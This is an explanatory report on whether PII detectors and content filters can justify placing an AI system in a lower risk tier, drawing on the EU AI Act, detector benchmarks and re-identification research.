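# Can automated PII and content filters justify placing an AI system in a lower risk tier?

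## What a risk tier is and what a filter is supposed to change

A risk tier is a category that determines which legal or internal duties apply to an AI system. Lawmakers write tiers into statutes, and companies and public bodies set their own for the systems they build or buy. A system in a high tier typically needs a formal assessment, detailed documentation and human supervision, while one in the lowest tier may have no requirements.

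Many AI systems run behind automated filters. A detector for personally identifiable information (PII) finds personal details in text and usually masks them. A content filter checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags prohibited material. Owners sometimes argue that such a filter removes the danger that put their system in its tier, so the system should move down. This move, called a tier downgrade, puts the system in a lower tier than it would be in without the safeguard.

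### Why rules sort systems into tiers

The best-known tiers are those of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. *Recital 26*, in the Act's preamble, explains that the tiers exist so that the type and content of the rules match the intensity and scope of the risks. Most software that counts as AI poses little danger. *Risk levels*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters, product suggestions and customer service chatbots as examples of applications that face minimal rules or none.

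The European Commission describes four levels of risk under the EU AI Act. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It places strict obligations on "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on a system's purpose. It requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and imposes no duties on everything else, which is the vast majority of AI in use.

Private schemes work differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes three tiers for the AI agents that an organisation builds for itself. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as its autonomy, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how sensitive its data are. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier whatever its average, so that eleven mild scores cannot hide one serious risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) describes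 different organisations' approaches as divergent and sometimes incompatible. A filter that justifies a lower tier under one scheme may therefore make no difference under another.

### What a lower tier saves

The Commission's list of obligations for high-risk systems covers risk assessment and mitigation, good-quality data, activity logs, detailed documentation, clear information for whoever deploys the system, human oversight, and a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 16 of the Act, reproduced by activeMind.legal, adds procedural duties for the provider, the firm that offers the system, which must run a quality management system, keep documents and logs, put the system through a conformity assessment before sale, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment,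 and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

When a provider needs an outside assessor, BSI, a certification company, charges 2,390 euros a day to examine the provider's quality management system (BSI, 2025). Staff time and delay probably cost more. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the top tier requires third-party validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting and perhaps a board vote, while the bottom tier requires things like documentation, audit logs and basic human supervision.

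A lower risk tier does not always remove every obligation. Article 6(3) of the AI Act contains an exception, the derogation, for systems that appear on the high-risk list but pose no significant risk of harm. A provider that relies on it must still document its assessment and register the system. The European Commission's reform proposal would have dropped the registration requirement. The digital rights network EDRi objected in *AI Omnibus* that this would turn the Act into a form of self-regulation. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept registration in a simplified form.

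Because duties grow with assessed risk, owners have a reason to want a low assessment. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever reading of risk suits it. One of their examples is a firm that estimates the probability of harm purely from recorded incidents. The firm can lower its estimate by recording very little, since a harm that nobody has observed gets a probability of zero. An owner who asks for a downgrade may be sincere and may have a good filter, but the incentive is a reason to examine the argument as well as the conclusion.

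### Two systems behind filters

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a bank uses it to fill vacancies. The AI Act calls the company the provider and the bank the deployer, and the European Commission explains the two roles with a nearly identical example. Before the tool reads a CV, a PII detector removes the applicant's name. Names often hint at sex and ethnic origin, so the company argues that its tool cannot discriminate on those grounds and belongs in a lower tier than other recruitment software.

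Suppose a hospital uses an assistant to draft letters from patient notes. A PII detector masks the notes before the model processes them, and a content filter checks each draft before it leaves the system. The hospital argues that the model never receives identifiable patient data and that nothing harmful can leave the system.

The framework of Liu and colleagues shows what the hospital could gain from masking. Their illustrative profile for decision support tools, including clinical ones, scores 17 points over the twelve dimensions, an average of only 1.42. The profile still lands in the top tier because some of these tools work on regulated data, which scores a 3. If masking persuaded an assessor to lower that score to 2, no dimension would score a 3, and the tool would drop to the middle tier, removing the case for third-party validation. It could not drop to the bottom tier, because its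 decision scope, potential reach and aggregation of data each score a 2 as well.

### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk a system poses before accounting for its safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after accounting for how well those safeguards actually work. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk* illustrates this for managers with water flowing through a filter, where inherent risk is the water above the filter and residual risk is the smaller pool below.

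The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. To see which part a filter changes, it helps to split the probability in two, as Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, does in a proposed method for evaluating deployed AI systems. For one kind of failure and one use of the system, the expected loss is

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity of that harm.

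In the hospital example, suppose the failure is a draft that contains the wrong patient's details. The content filter reduces the chance that such a draft reaches a reader by stopping some of them. The PII detector mostly reduces the chance that the model writes one, since a model cannot repeat a name it never received. Severity is harder to reduce, because catching other drafts does not lessen the harm to a patient whose name and diagnosis slip past both filters.

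Srivastava also points out that a system can cause harm without failing, through behaviour its designers intended. The equation leaves out such cases, and they matter for the bank. A ranking tool may work as designed and still reject people who could do the job.

Official definitions of inherent risk differ on whether to count existing safeguards. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in *Inherent risk assessment*, tells government bodies to rate inherent risk assuming that existing baseline controls are in place. An agency whose systems already mask personal data could then treat the masking as part of the baseline, and the filter would lower the "inherent" rating without anyone having to argue for a downgrade. Only the stricter definition, which excludes all safeguards, makes the downgrade explicit.

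### What counts as identifying

NIST, the US standards institute, has a two-part definition of PII in its glossary. The first part covers information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, such as a name, a social security number or a date and place of birth. The second covers any other information "linked or linkable" to an individual, such as medical, educational, financial and employment information. The second part covers nearly everything in a CV or a patient's notes if someone can connect the text to its subject.

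A direct identifier is a detail that points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier is a detail that many people share but that can single someone out when combined with others. TechTarget, in *personally identifiable information (PII)*, lists passport information as a direct identifier and race and date of birth as quasi-identifiers. In the bank's CVs, the name and email address are direct identifiers, while the university, graduation year and last employer are quasi-identifiers. In the hospital's notes, a patient number is a direct identifier, while an age, an admission date and an uncommon diagnosis are quasi-identifiers.

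Whether information counts as PII depends on context. According to the archived page *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, US government guidance does not tie the term to any single category of information and calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether someone could identify the individual. NIST's de-identification guidance therefore treats removing identifiers and transforming quasi-identifiers as separate techniques, and warns that some tools mask personal information without sufficiently de-identifying it. Re-identification means working out who a person is after the direct identifiers have been removed.

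### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can make two kinds of mistake: it can let through something it should have caught, and it can flag something harmless. Suppose a PII detector reads a batch of notes with 100 identifiers and 1,000 other words in it. It finds 95 of the identifiers and raises 20 false alarms. (The numbers are made up, for the arithmetic.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
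|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless words | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Total | 115 | 985 | 1,100 |

Four measures come out of this table.

- Recall is the share of the items a filter should catch that it does catch: 95 of 100, or 95%.
- The miss rate is one minus recall: 5 of 100, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that the filter was right to flag: 95 of 115, or about 83%.
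- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

The same measures apply to a content filter, with prompts or drafts in place of words. None of them is much use alone. A detector that masked every word would have perfect recall, but the hospital could not use the remaining text to write a letter. Precision also depends on how much harmless text surrounds the identifiers. With 10,000 harmless words instead of 1,000, and the same false positive rate, the detector would raise 200 false alarms and its precision would fall to about 32%, even though its ability to spot names had not changed.

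The miss rate matters most for a tier downgrade, because the items a filter misses make up the residual risk. False alarms matter less directly. They spoil useful text and annoy staff, who then have a reason to loosen the filter or switch it off.

### Where filters sit

A filter can run at three points. It can check a prompt or document before the model receives it, as the PII detectors do in both examples. It can check the model's output, as the hospital's content filter does. It can also check stored material, either the logs a system keeps of past use or the text developers use to train a model.

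Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 mentions all of these except the logs, in a passage about preventing non-consensual sexual images. The possible safeguards it lists include data cleaning, prompt guardrails, output controls, and content classification and filtering. It also lists refusal training, which is not a filter in the sense used here because it changes the model itself.

What a filter can achieve depends on where it sits in the system. An input filter removes names before the text reaches the model, but it doesn't affect what the model does with the remaining text. An output filter runs after the model has processed patient data, so it can't keep that data out of the model. Removing personal data from the logs protects people if someone later steals or reuses the logs, but it doesn't help an applicant the tool has already ranked last.

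### The downgrade argument, premise by premise

Laid out in full, the case for a lower tier has four premises.

1. The system is in its present tier because of a certain harm.
2. The filter prevents that harm.
3. The filter does so reliably enough.
4. The rule that sets the tier allows safeguards to count.

If all four hold, the system belongs in a lower tier. Each of them can fail separately.

Removing names from CVs may not be enough to put the bank's tool in a lower risk tier. The Commission lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use, and a CV with the name removed is still used for recruitment. If the use sets the tier, the harm that comes from names may be only part of the reason for that tier, or not a reason at all.

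The second premise concerns whether the filter targets the relevant risk. Removing names stops the tool from ranking people by name, but it can still rank them by anything else that correlates with sex or origin, such as a women's football club listed under hobbies. A content filter built to catch abusive language will pass a polite letter that states the wrong dose.

Only the third premise is about error rates, so a vendor who reports excellent recall has supplied evidence for that premise alone. Recall isn't enough to establish it, because how reliable the filter must be depends on how many letters the hospital sends and how much harm a single bad one can do. The fourth premise depends on the text of the rule, because even a perfect filter won't change the tier if the rule ignores safeguards.

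People disagree about whether rules should accept premise 4. Supporters argue that giving credit for safeguards rewards owners for building them and keeps duties in proportion to the danger that remains. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring scheme for AI risk, follows this approach by including residual risk among the modifiers in its score. Opponents argue that a tier should reflect inherent risk because safeguards fail. Srivastava's method classifies systems this way, keeping the "high-consequence" label on any system whose possible consequences are severe or irreversible, whatever controls surround it.

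## How PII detectors work and how much they miss

The hospital's case for a lower tier depends on software that finds identifiers in patient notes. There are three main kinds of such software, and they tend to fail on different words. Suppose a note contains this line:

> Pt olivia hart (NHS 943 476 5919, b. 3/12/61) moved from SMH. Dr Lam, pager 4417, to review.

It contains six identifiers: the patient's name, her NHS number (the patient number used in England), her birth date, the initials of the hospital she came from, a doctor's name and a pager number.

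### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detector is a list of patterns. Each pattern describes the shape of an identifier, such as digits separated by two slashes for a date, and the software masks whatever fits. Some identifiers also contain a checksum, a digit computed from the others, which helps the software reject numbers that merely have the right length. To check an NHS number, the software multiplies the first nine digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, adds the results, divides the sum by 11 and subtracts the remainder from 11. The result should match the last digit. If the sum is 299, for example, the remainder is 2, so the last digit should be 9.

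Patterns would mask the NHS number and the birth date. They would leave both names, because names have no fixed shape, and probably "SMH" and the pager number too. A rule that masked every four-digit number would catch the pager number but would also mask years and test results. If a nurse mistypes the last digit of the NHS number as 8, a detector that requires a valid checksum leaves the number in the note, even though the other nine digits are enough to work out the correct one. Patterns also need rewriting for each country, and *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) gives US and UK phone numbers as an example.

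Pattern matching alone tends to have high precision and low recall. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested an open-source toolkit on intensive-care nursing notes whose real identifiers had been replaced with realistic fakes. Pattern matching found 25.7% of the identifiers, with 87.1% precision. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, got 57.4% recall and 96.4% precision from pattern matching on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas notes, which probably explains much of the difference.

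### Trained named-entity recognition

A named-entity recognition (NER) model learns from text in which people have marked the names, places and organisations. It labels each word of a new text using the word itself and its neighbours, so it can find names that aren't on any list. In the example, "Dr" is a strong hint that Lam is a person.

The patient's name is harder to detect because the nurse typed it in lower case. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated examples of this failure in Microsoft's *Presidio*, a free toolkit that combines NER with patterns, rules and checksums. Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but missed it in "hey olivia". It also found the name in "i am Lam" but missed it in "I am Lam", which is harder to explain. An NER model might label "SMH", elsewhere in the nurse's line, as an organisation,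 but it has no label for pager numbers unless someone marked them in the training text.

Nearby words also help detectors recognize numbers, as "Zip Code" does in "Zip Code 209011". For *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, Singh and Narayanan (2025) generated 17,000 passages, some with such clues and some without, and ran three open tools on them, including Presidio. Every passage contained at least one identifier, but in 28% of the runs the tool found no personal information.

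NER models also do worse on text from sources they weren't trained on. Burkin cites an earlier test in which a model trained on one set of clinical records found 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. The clinical NER model in his own toolkit did much better, finding 87.0% of all identifiers at 58.3% precision. General-purpose models also tend to mislabel drugs, diagnoses and body parts in medical text as names. When Palacios and colleagues combined such a model with pattern matching, recall was 77.3% but precision was only 34.4%.

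### Language models given instructions

A large language model can do the same job from written instructions. In their basic prompt, Palacios and colleagues listed the 18 kinds of identifier in the "Safe Harbor" rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and told the model to return the note with each identifier replaced by a placeholder. Burkin's toolkit has a more cautious design, in which the model returns only a list of the identifiers. Ordinary software then finds and masks those strings in the note, ignoring any that the model invented or reworded.

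On the example line, a good model would probably catch both names, the NHS number and the birth date. It would be more likely to miss "SMH" and the pager number. Palacios and colleagues reviewed 211 misses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, and found that 61 were local identifiers like these, mostly hospital abbreviations and building names. They blame the instructions more than the model, because the prompt didn't indicate that these strings were identifying. When the prompt named four local categories, the model caught 48 of the 61. A hospital could do the same, but a staff member would first have to draw up the local list. The gain might also be smaller elsewhere, since the researchers wrote the extra instructions after studying the model's errors on the same notes.

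In Burkin's nursing notes, Google's Gemma 4, a language model small enough to run on one graphics card, found 95.6% of the identifiers by itself at 87.6% precision, far better than either of the older methods. But language models also fail in ways the older methods don't. Of the eight that Palacios and colleagues tested, one cut its output short and lost part of the note, and another masked so much under the basic prompt that its precision was 19.8%.

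### Combining detectors

The usual way to combine detectors is to mask anything that any of them flags. This raises recall because the detectors miss different things, but it lowers precision because their false alarms add up. Burkin's NER model and language model together found 98.7% of the identifiers, but precision fell to 57.1%. Most of the gain came from places, where the NER model found 19 of the 23 that the language model had missed. Adding patterns to these two did not measurably improve recall.

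A hospital can also look up the patient's name and numbers in its own records and search the note for them. Burkin's toolkit and Stanford's TiDE system can both do this, though Burkin had no records to test it with. Palacios and colleagues ran TiDE on 49 neurology notes and found a recall of 0.976 with the patients' details and 0.971 without them. The details made almost no difference there, although they might matter more where the starting recall is lower.

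A language model can help by checking another detector's output. Burkin let his model reject anything that only the NER model had flagged, except places and organisations, and precision rose by 11.9 points with two extra misses. But when the same model reviewed its own findings, it rejected a quarter of the true identifiers, and recall fell to 71.1%. A vendor's claim that "a second AI pass" verifies the masking therefore doesn't establish whether the masking improved.

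### Why Presidio scores 0.97 in one test and 0.07 in another

Two tests from 2026 gave such different results for the same tool that a system owner could support very different claims about it by choosing which test to cite.

The favorable result comes from *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026). RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages from US tobacco litigation that researchers use to test document-sorting software. Larson and Leach wanted to remove the personal data, preferably automatically, before releasing a corrected version. They ran four detectors on 1,773 pages that people had already annotated. Presidio found a social security number on 97% of the pages that contained one, Google's tool on 93%, Amazon's on 77% and Microsoft's Azure service on 70%.

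For *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 13,427 records in 25 languages, containing fictitious personal details of 51 types, and ran five detectors on a sample of 1,000 records. Each detail has a sensitivity level, which is unrelated to risk tiers. At the highest sensitivity level, Presidio's recall was 0.07, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both general-purpose language models.

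Most of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Social security numbers are in the middle of REDACT's scale, with names, passport numbers and other direct identifiers. The highest level is for details such as religion, health, sexual orientation, union membership, criminal offences and date of birth. Presidio can recognise a social security number by its format, but it can't recognise "allergy to penicillin" that way.

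Larson and Leach found the same weakness but didn't include it in the 0.97 figure. They recorded eleven types of sensitive detail, seven of which none of the four tools could detect. The tools also couldn't tell a home address from an employer's. In the full collection, social security numbers make up only about 7% of the sensitive details in their count by type, so a detector that caught 97% of those numbers and nothing else would have an overall recall of about 6.5%. The two studies don't really contradict each other, because Presidio detects a few types of detail well and one study's headline figure is for one of those types.

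Other differences between the tests have the same effect. The tobacco pages come from American litigation, while REDACT is split equally among 25 languages. Larson and Leach scored whole pages, while Vats and colleagues scored every mention, an average of 24 per record. REDACT also includes partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Presidio found only 2% of these, compared with 23% of complete mentions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 78% and 84% of the partial mentions.

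Presidio's recall was also only 0.07 on what REDACT calls obfuscated mentions, but not all of these mentions are sensitive. Some are words like "REDACTED", and missing them exposes no personal information because someone has already masked the identifier. Others are real identifiers garbled by scanning errors, which a human reader could often repair.

Larson and Leach gave up on automatic detection and had people annotate the pages by hand. They found sensitive data on 15,956 of them.

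### The best clinical results

Detectors built for hospitals do much better than Presidio did in REDACT. After finalizing his settings, Burkin ran his toolkit and several open tools on notes he had set aside, discharge summaries with generated identifiers, and synthetic search queries like those a doctor might type. The table gives recall, with precision in brackets, both in percent. The recall-first version of the toolkit uses patterns, NER and a language model, while the precision-first version leaves out NER.

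| | Nursing notes | Discharge summaries | Synthetic queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin's toolkit, recall first | 98.9 (54.3) | 95.3 (95.9) | 99.7 (96.7) |
| Burkin's toolkit, precision first | 96.5 (83.2) | 94.0 (99.3) | 99.6 (99.6) |
| deid, a rule-based tool from 2008 | 97.3 (72.6) | 92.1 (95.8) | 85.9 (94.7) |
| Stanford/Penn, a trained clinical model | 96.1 (63.6) | 73.8 (98.3) | 99.7 (97.7) |
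| GLiNER, a general detector | 76.8 (11.1) | 61.7 (56.7) | 99.2 (70.7) |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9 (59.2) | 28.8 (96.4) | 70.2 (96.7) |

The recall-first version missed 10 of 889 identifiers in the nursing notes, which is a very good result. Nearly half of what it masked was not an identifier, but these false alarms removed only 0.57% of the other text. A hospital that cares most about privacy might well accept the false alarms in order to miss fewer identifiers.

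It is less clear how far the result applies to other hospitals. All the real notes came from one Boston hospital, and none contained the patients' original identifiers. The old rule-based tool did about as well as the new toolkit on the nursing notes, but the old tool's makers had written special lists for those notes. In the discharge summaries, much of the toolkit's lead over the Stanford/Penn model comes from names that Burkin's own software had inserted where the original text did not indicate what was missing. Both found more than 99% of the other identifiers.

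Similar caution applies to the low scores of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which may partly reflect a mismatch between what the model is built to detect and what Burkin counted. The small, free model masks eight fixed categories, which don't clearly cover some things in the hospital notes, such as the names of hospitals. Burkin also ran it with its default settings. OpenAI reports 98% recall for the same model on a public benchmark of synthetic text, and says that a little additional training on a specialised domain raised a combined score of precision and recall from 54% to 96%. But the hospital would have the same mismatch if it installed the model without adapting it.

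### Masking too much

Zhou and colleagues studied transcripts of 1,000 online mathematics lessons from a US tutoring platform, which had masked them using Presidio with some custom rules. Of the 4,648 messages with something masked, 65% contained a mask that hid nothing personal. Many of these mistakes involved numbers. The software had masked part of the answer to 9351 / 7 as a driver's licence. A subtraction like "500 - 70 - 2000" groups its digits like a social security number, and software can't rule it out with a checksum because social security numbers don't have one.

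The researchers then built a corrected version of the transcripts and tested detectors on it. Presidio's recall was 0.75 or 0.78, depending on which NER model it used, and its precision was about 0.25. One version flagged 3,386 false dates in transcripts that contained only three or four real ones. The best language model setup, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, raised precision to 0.89, but its recall was 0.76. In this test, it made far fewer false alarms than Presidio but missed about as much PII. The researchers never had the original text and started from what Presidio had masked, which probably inflates Presidio's recall.

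Masking too much text in hospital records can itself be dangerous. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) had a physician and a computer scientist review 500 false alarms from each of several detectors. On one set of discharge summaries, 444 of the 500 false alarms from the tool Deidentify removed clinically relevant information, compared with 252 for Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta. On a set of referral letters, the numbers were much lower, between 14 and 89. Physicians rated most of the clinically relevant removals as serious.

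If the detector removes a test result or part of the patient's history, the assistant's draft letter may leave it out or get it wrong. The hospital will then have reduced a privacy risk but added a clinical risk that an assessor who looks only at recall won't notice.

### Why a reported recall can be too high

A detector's recall depends on what evaluators decide it should have found. Several common choices make recall overstate the protection a patient or job applicant gets.

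Tests of PII detectors sometimes leave out certain identifiers. Larson and Leach didn't annotate people's names, because names are all over the tobacco pages and most of them are harmless there. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that Presidio's score of 0.97 is no evidence about names and so is no use to the bank, whose detector exists to remove names from CVs. The bank could still learn from the audit how much else a CV may contain. In an earlier sample of the collection's résumés, 44% gave a date of birth, 20% a place of birth and 11% a marital or family status, though many of these résumés are decades old and applicants today may disclose less. OpenAI also left some identifiers out of its test of Privacy Filter, excluding the benchmark's categories that had no counterpart among the model's own eight.

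Synthetic test text can be too easy. GLiNER found 99% of the identifiers in the synthetic queries in Burkin's table, but only 77% in the nursing notes and 62% in the discharge summaries. Language models often state personal details explicitly, as in "Religion: Catholic", whereas a real note may only mention that the patient asked for a priest. Vats and colleagues accept that this may have helped the language models detect REDACT's most sensitive details. They haven't yet measured how well scores on their synthetic records predict scores on real ones.

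Detectors can also get credit for finding only part of an identifier. REDACT's main score counts a detail as found if the detector marks any part of it with the right type, and Burkin counts any overlap. Under either rule, a detector that masks "hart" and leaves "olivia" would get full credit for the patient's name. Some leniency makes sense because people disagree about whether "Dr" is part of a name. But Philter, another clinical tool in Burkin's test, touched 99.4% of the identifiers in the discharge summaries and covered only 83.3% of their characters. Palacios and colleagues are stricter and count a partly masked identifier as a miss.

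Some studies report accuracy instead of recall, but accuracy is a worse measure of how much a detector misses. Most words in a note don't identify anyone, so a detector can classify nearly all the words correctly and still miss many identifiers. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that Deidentify classified 98% of the words in the discharge summaries correctly but missed 17% of the identifying ones.

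Errors in the answer key, the identifiers marked by human annotators, are the hardest problem to spot. Palacios and colleagues had three trained annotators mark 5,322 identifiers in their 100 notes. The language models masked 414 further strings, which counted as false alarms. An expert reviewed 49 of these in context and found that all were real identifiers the annotators had missed, mostly local names and abbreviations like "SMH".

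The team corrected the key for the ten notes with the most disagreement, adding 227 identifiers, and scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the basic prompt again. On those notes its recall fell from 0.972 to 0.847, so its miss rate was more than five times what the original key had shown. That choice of notes makes the result close to a worst case. But the team added only the 22 terms that the expert had confirmed, so there may be identifiers that nobody has found yet.

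An incomplete answer key makes a detector's precision look too low, which vendors have good reason to investigate. It can also make recall look too high if the detector and the annotators miss the same things, and no one has a commercial reason to look for that error. Burkin's discharge summaries could have this problem because their key consists of whatever an earlier de-identification process found. An assessor considering a lower risk tier should ask who made the key and whether anyone checked it for omissions, preferably on a sample of the organisation's own documents.

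### What the makers say about their own tools

Microsoft and OpenAI don't claim as much for their PII detectors as the hospital wants to. Microsoft warns that "there is no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information" and tells users to add other protections. In the model card for Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) calls the tool an aid to redaction and warns against treating it as a guarantee of anonymity, legal compliance or safety. OpenAI advises particular caution in fields such as human resources, medicine and finance, the last two of which cover the hospital and the bank, and recommends keeping human review available for sensitive uses.

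Disclaimers like these are partly legal protection, and they don't show that a tool performs badly. OpenAI's list of known failures is more useful because it matches what the independent tests found: uncommon names, initials and identifiers specific to one field. The model's eight categories are also fixed unless the user trains it further, and none is for religion, health or sex.

OpenAI warns that the model may be more likely to miss names that are rare in its training data or that follow unfamiliar conventions. This matters especially to the bank because, if its detector has the same weakness, it will more often leave names in the CVs of minority applicants, whom the masking was meant to protect.

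## Identifying people from the text a detector leaves behind

Suppose the hospital had a perfect PII detector, which masked every name, number and address in its notes. Someone could still work out who a patient is, because the rest of the text describes her. Say that another line of Olivia Hart's notes calls her a 64-year-old retired midwife with type 1 diabetes, and that the hospital serves a town of 60,000 people. Each of those details fits hundreds of people in the town, but together they probably fit only her. (The shares in the table are made up, for the arithmetic.)

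| Detail | Share of the remaining people who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | | 60,000 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 30,000 |
| Aged 64 | 1 in 75 | 400 |
| Worked as a midwife | 1 in 100 | 4 |
| Has type 1 diabetes | 1 in 200 | 0.02 |

The last figure is the expected number of people who would fit the whole description by chance. Because it is so far below one, Olivia Hart, who fits the description, is almost certainly the only person who does.

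Someone who knows only a person's quasi-identifiers can't distinguish that person from others who share them. If k people share them, each is k-anonymous, and a guess at which one the text describes has a 1 in k chance of being right. Without the detail about diabetes, Olivia Hart would be 4-anonymous. A common minimum for k is five. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK's standard for health data as an example, and calls the threshold fairly lenient because a United Nations office accepts a risk of at most 5%, which requires a group of at least twenty. Even in a group of twenty, if everyone has the same diagnosis, an outsider learns Olivia Hart's diagnosis without knowing which of them she is.

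Each share in the table has to be a share of the people not yet ruled out, and general statistics can be a poor guide to that. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes a Chicago postcode occupied mainly by a retirement community, where fewer than 12 residents were under 65. Knowing that a resident there is 36 comes close to identifying them, though the same age would reveal little in most places.

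### How many people a birth date singles out

Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Replacing the ZIP code with the town lowered the figure to 53%, and replacing it with the county lowered it to 18%. Sweeney had also bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the same three details next to each voter's name, so anyone could use it to put names to hospital records that had none. The people Sweeney identified this way included the state's governor, William Weld.

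The 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle couldn't fully explain the gap between 87% and 61%, but suspected that part of it came from the 1990 data, which gave ages by ZIP code only in five-year bands.

Golle also found that giving only the month and year of birth, instead of the full date, cuts the share of people singled out from 63.3% to 4.2%. Giving only the year cuts it to 0.2%. The typical American under 50 shares a sex, ZIP code and birth year with about 200 people. A detector that reliably reduced every birth date to a year would therefore remove most of this risk, as long as the text contained nothing else about the person.

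People who are unique in the census also can't always be named. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports a test by Sweeney on volunteers who had given their DNA data to a research project. Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 (42%) of the 579 volunteers who had also given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. The other volunteers may have had the same three details as someone else or been missing from the records.

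### How likely a match is to be right

Organisations that release data without names sometimes argue that a match proves little. Their data covers only some of the population, so the record that seems to be your neighbour's could belong to a stranger with the same details. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, worked out how often that is true. Their model learns from a sample how common each detail is and which details tend to go together. From this it estimates p, the probability that a random person has a given combination. In a population of n people, the chance that someone known to have the combination is the only one is

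P(unique) = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

and the chance that a match is the right person, after some simplification, is

P(correct match) = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np).

The product np is the expected number of people who fit the description, shown in the last column of the table above. Without the diabetes detail, np for Olivia Hart is 4, so a match has about a 25% chance of being correct. With that detail, np falls to 0.02 and the chance rises to 99%.

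The model gives a 58% chance that Governor Weld's ZIP code, birth date and sex were unique, and a 77% chance that Sweeney identified him correctly. If the records had also included his number of children, five, the chance of a correct identification would have been 99.8%. Rocher and colleagues estimate that 15 demographic details would single out 99.98% of people in Massachusetts. Few databases hold that many details on each person, but a long patient history or a full CV easily could.

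### Testing masking tools by the risk that remains

Recall treats every identifier alike, so a detector gets as much credit for masking "female" as for masking a birth date. Krčo and colleagues instead used Rocher's formula to measure how identifiable a person still is after masking. (They quote the 87% figure without Golle's correction, but their results don't depend on it.)

The researchers started with the records of 100 real but unnamed people from a US census survey. They could draw on nine quasi-identifiers: state, sex, birth date, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. For each person, they picked five at random and added one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number or an email address. GPT-4.1 then wrote the details into a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting. One version of the texts gives the details in their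 standard form, and another uses slang, odd formatting or partly disguised spellings that a human reader would still understand. A final version contains only quasi-identifiers, which are implied but not stated.

Twelve tools masked the texts, and GPT-4.1, now acting as the attacker, tried to guess the missing details from what was left. If it guessed the direct identifier correctly, the person counted as identified. Otherwise, the researchers calculated the chance that the quasi-identifiers it had guessed correctly would lead to the right person in the US population. If that chance was above 20%, equivalent to picking from a group of fewer than five people, the person also counted as identified. The table gives the percentage of people identified.

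| | Standard form | Non-standard form | Implied only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| Average of the twelve tools | 44 | 69 | 28 |

Azure did best on the stated details, partly because it also removed a lot of harmless text. Most tools made little difference when the text only implied the details, though the attacker was also much less successful in those cases without any tool.

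The tools found most of the direct identifiers in standard form, so the 44% comes mainly from quasi-identifiers. In a separate test, Krčo and colleagues left out direct identifiers and varied the number of quasi-identifiers. With nine quasi-identifiers in the text, 60% of people were still identifiable after Presidio had run. Perfect recall on names could not have lowered that figure, because the text contained none. Tools like Presidio also start to miss direct identifiers when they are written in non-standard forms.

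Presidio also did much worse outside English. After it masked texts in standard form, 48% of people were still identified in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. The share stayed between 24% and 26% in all three languages for GPT-4.1, and between 14% and 16% for Azure.

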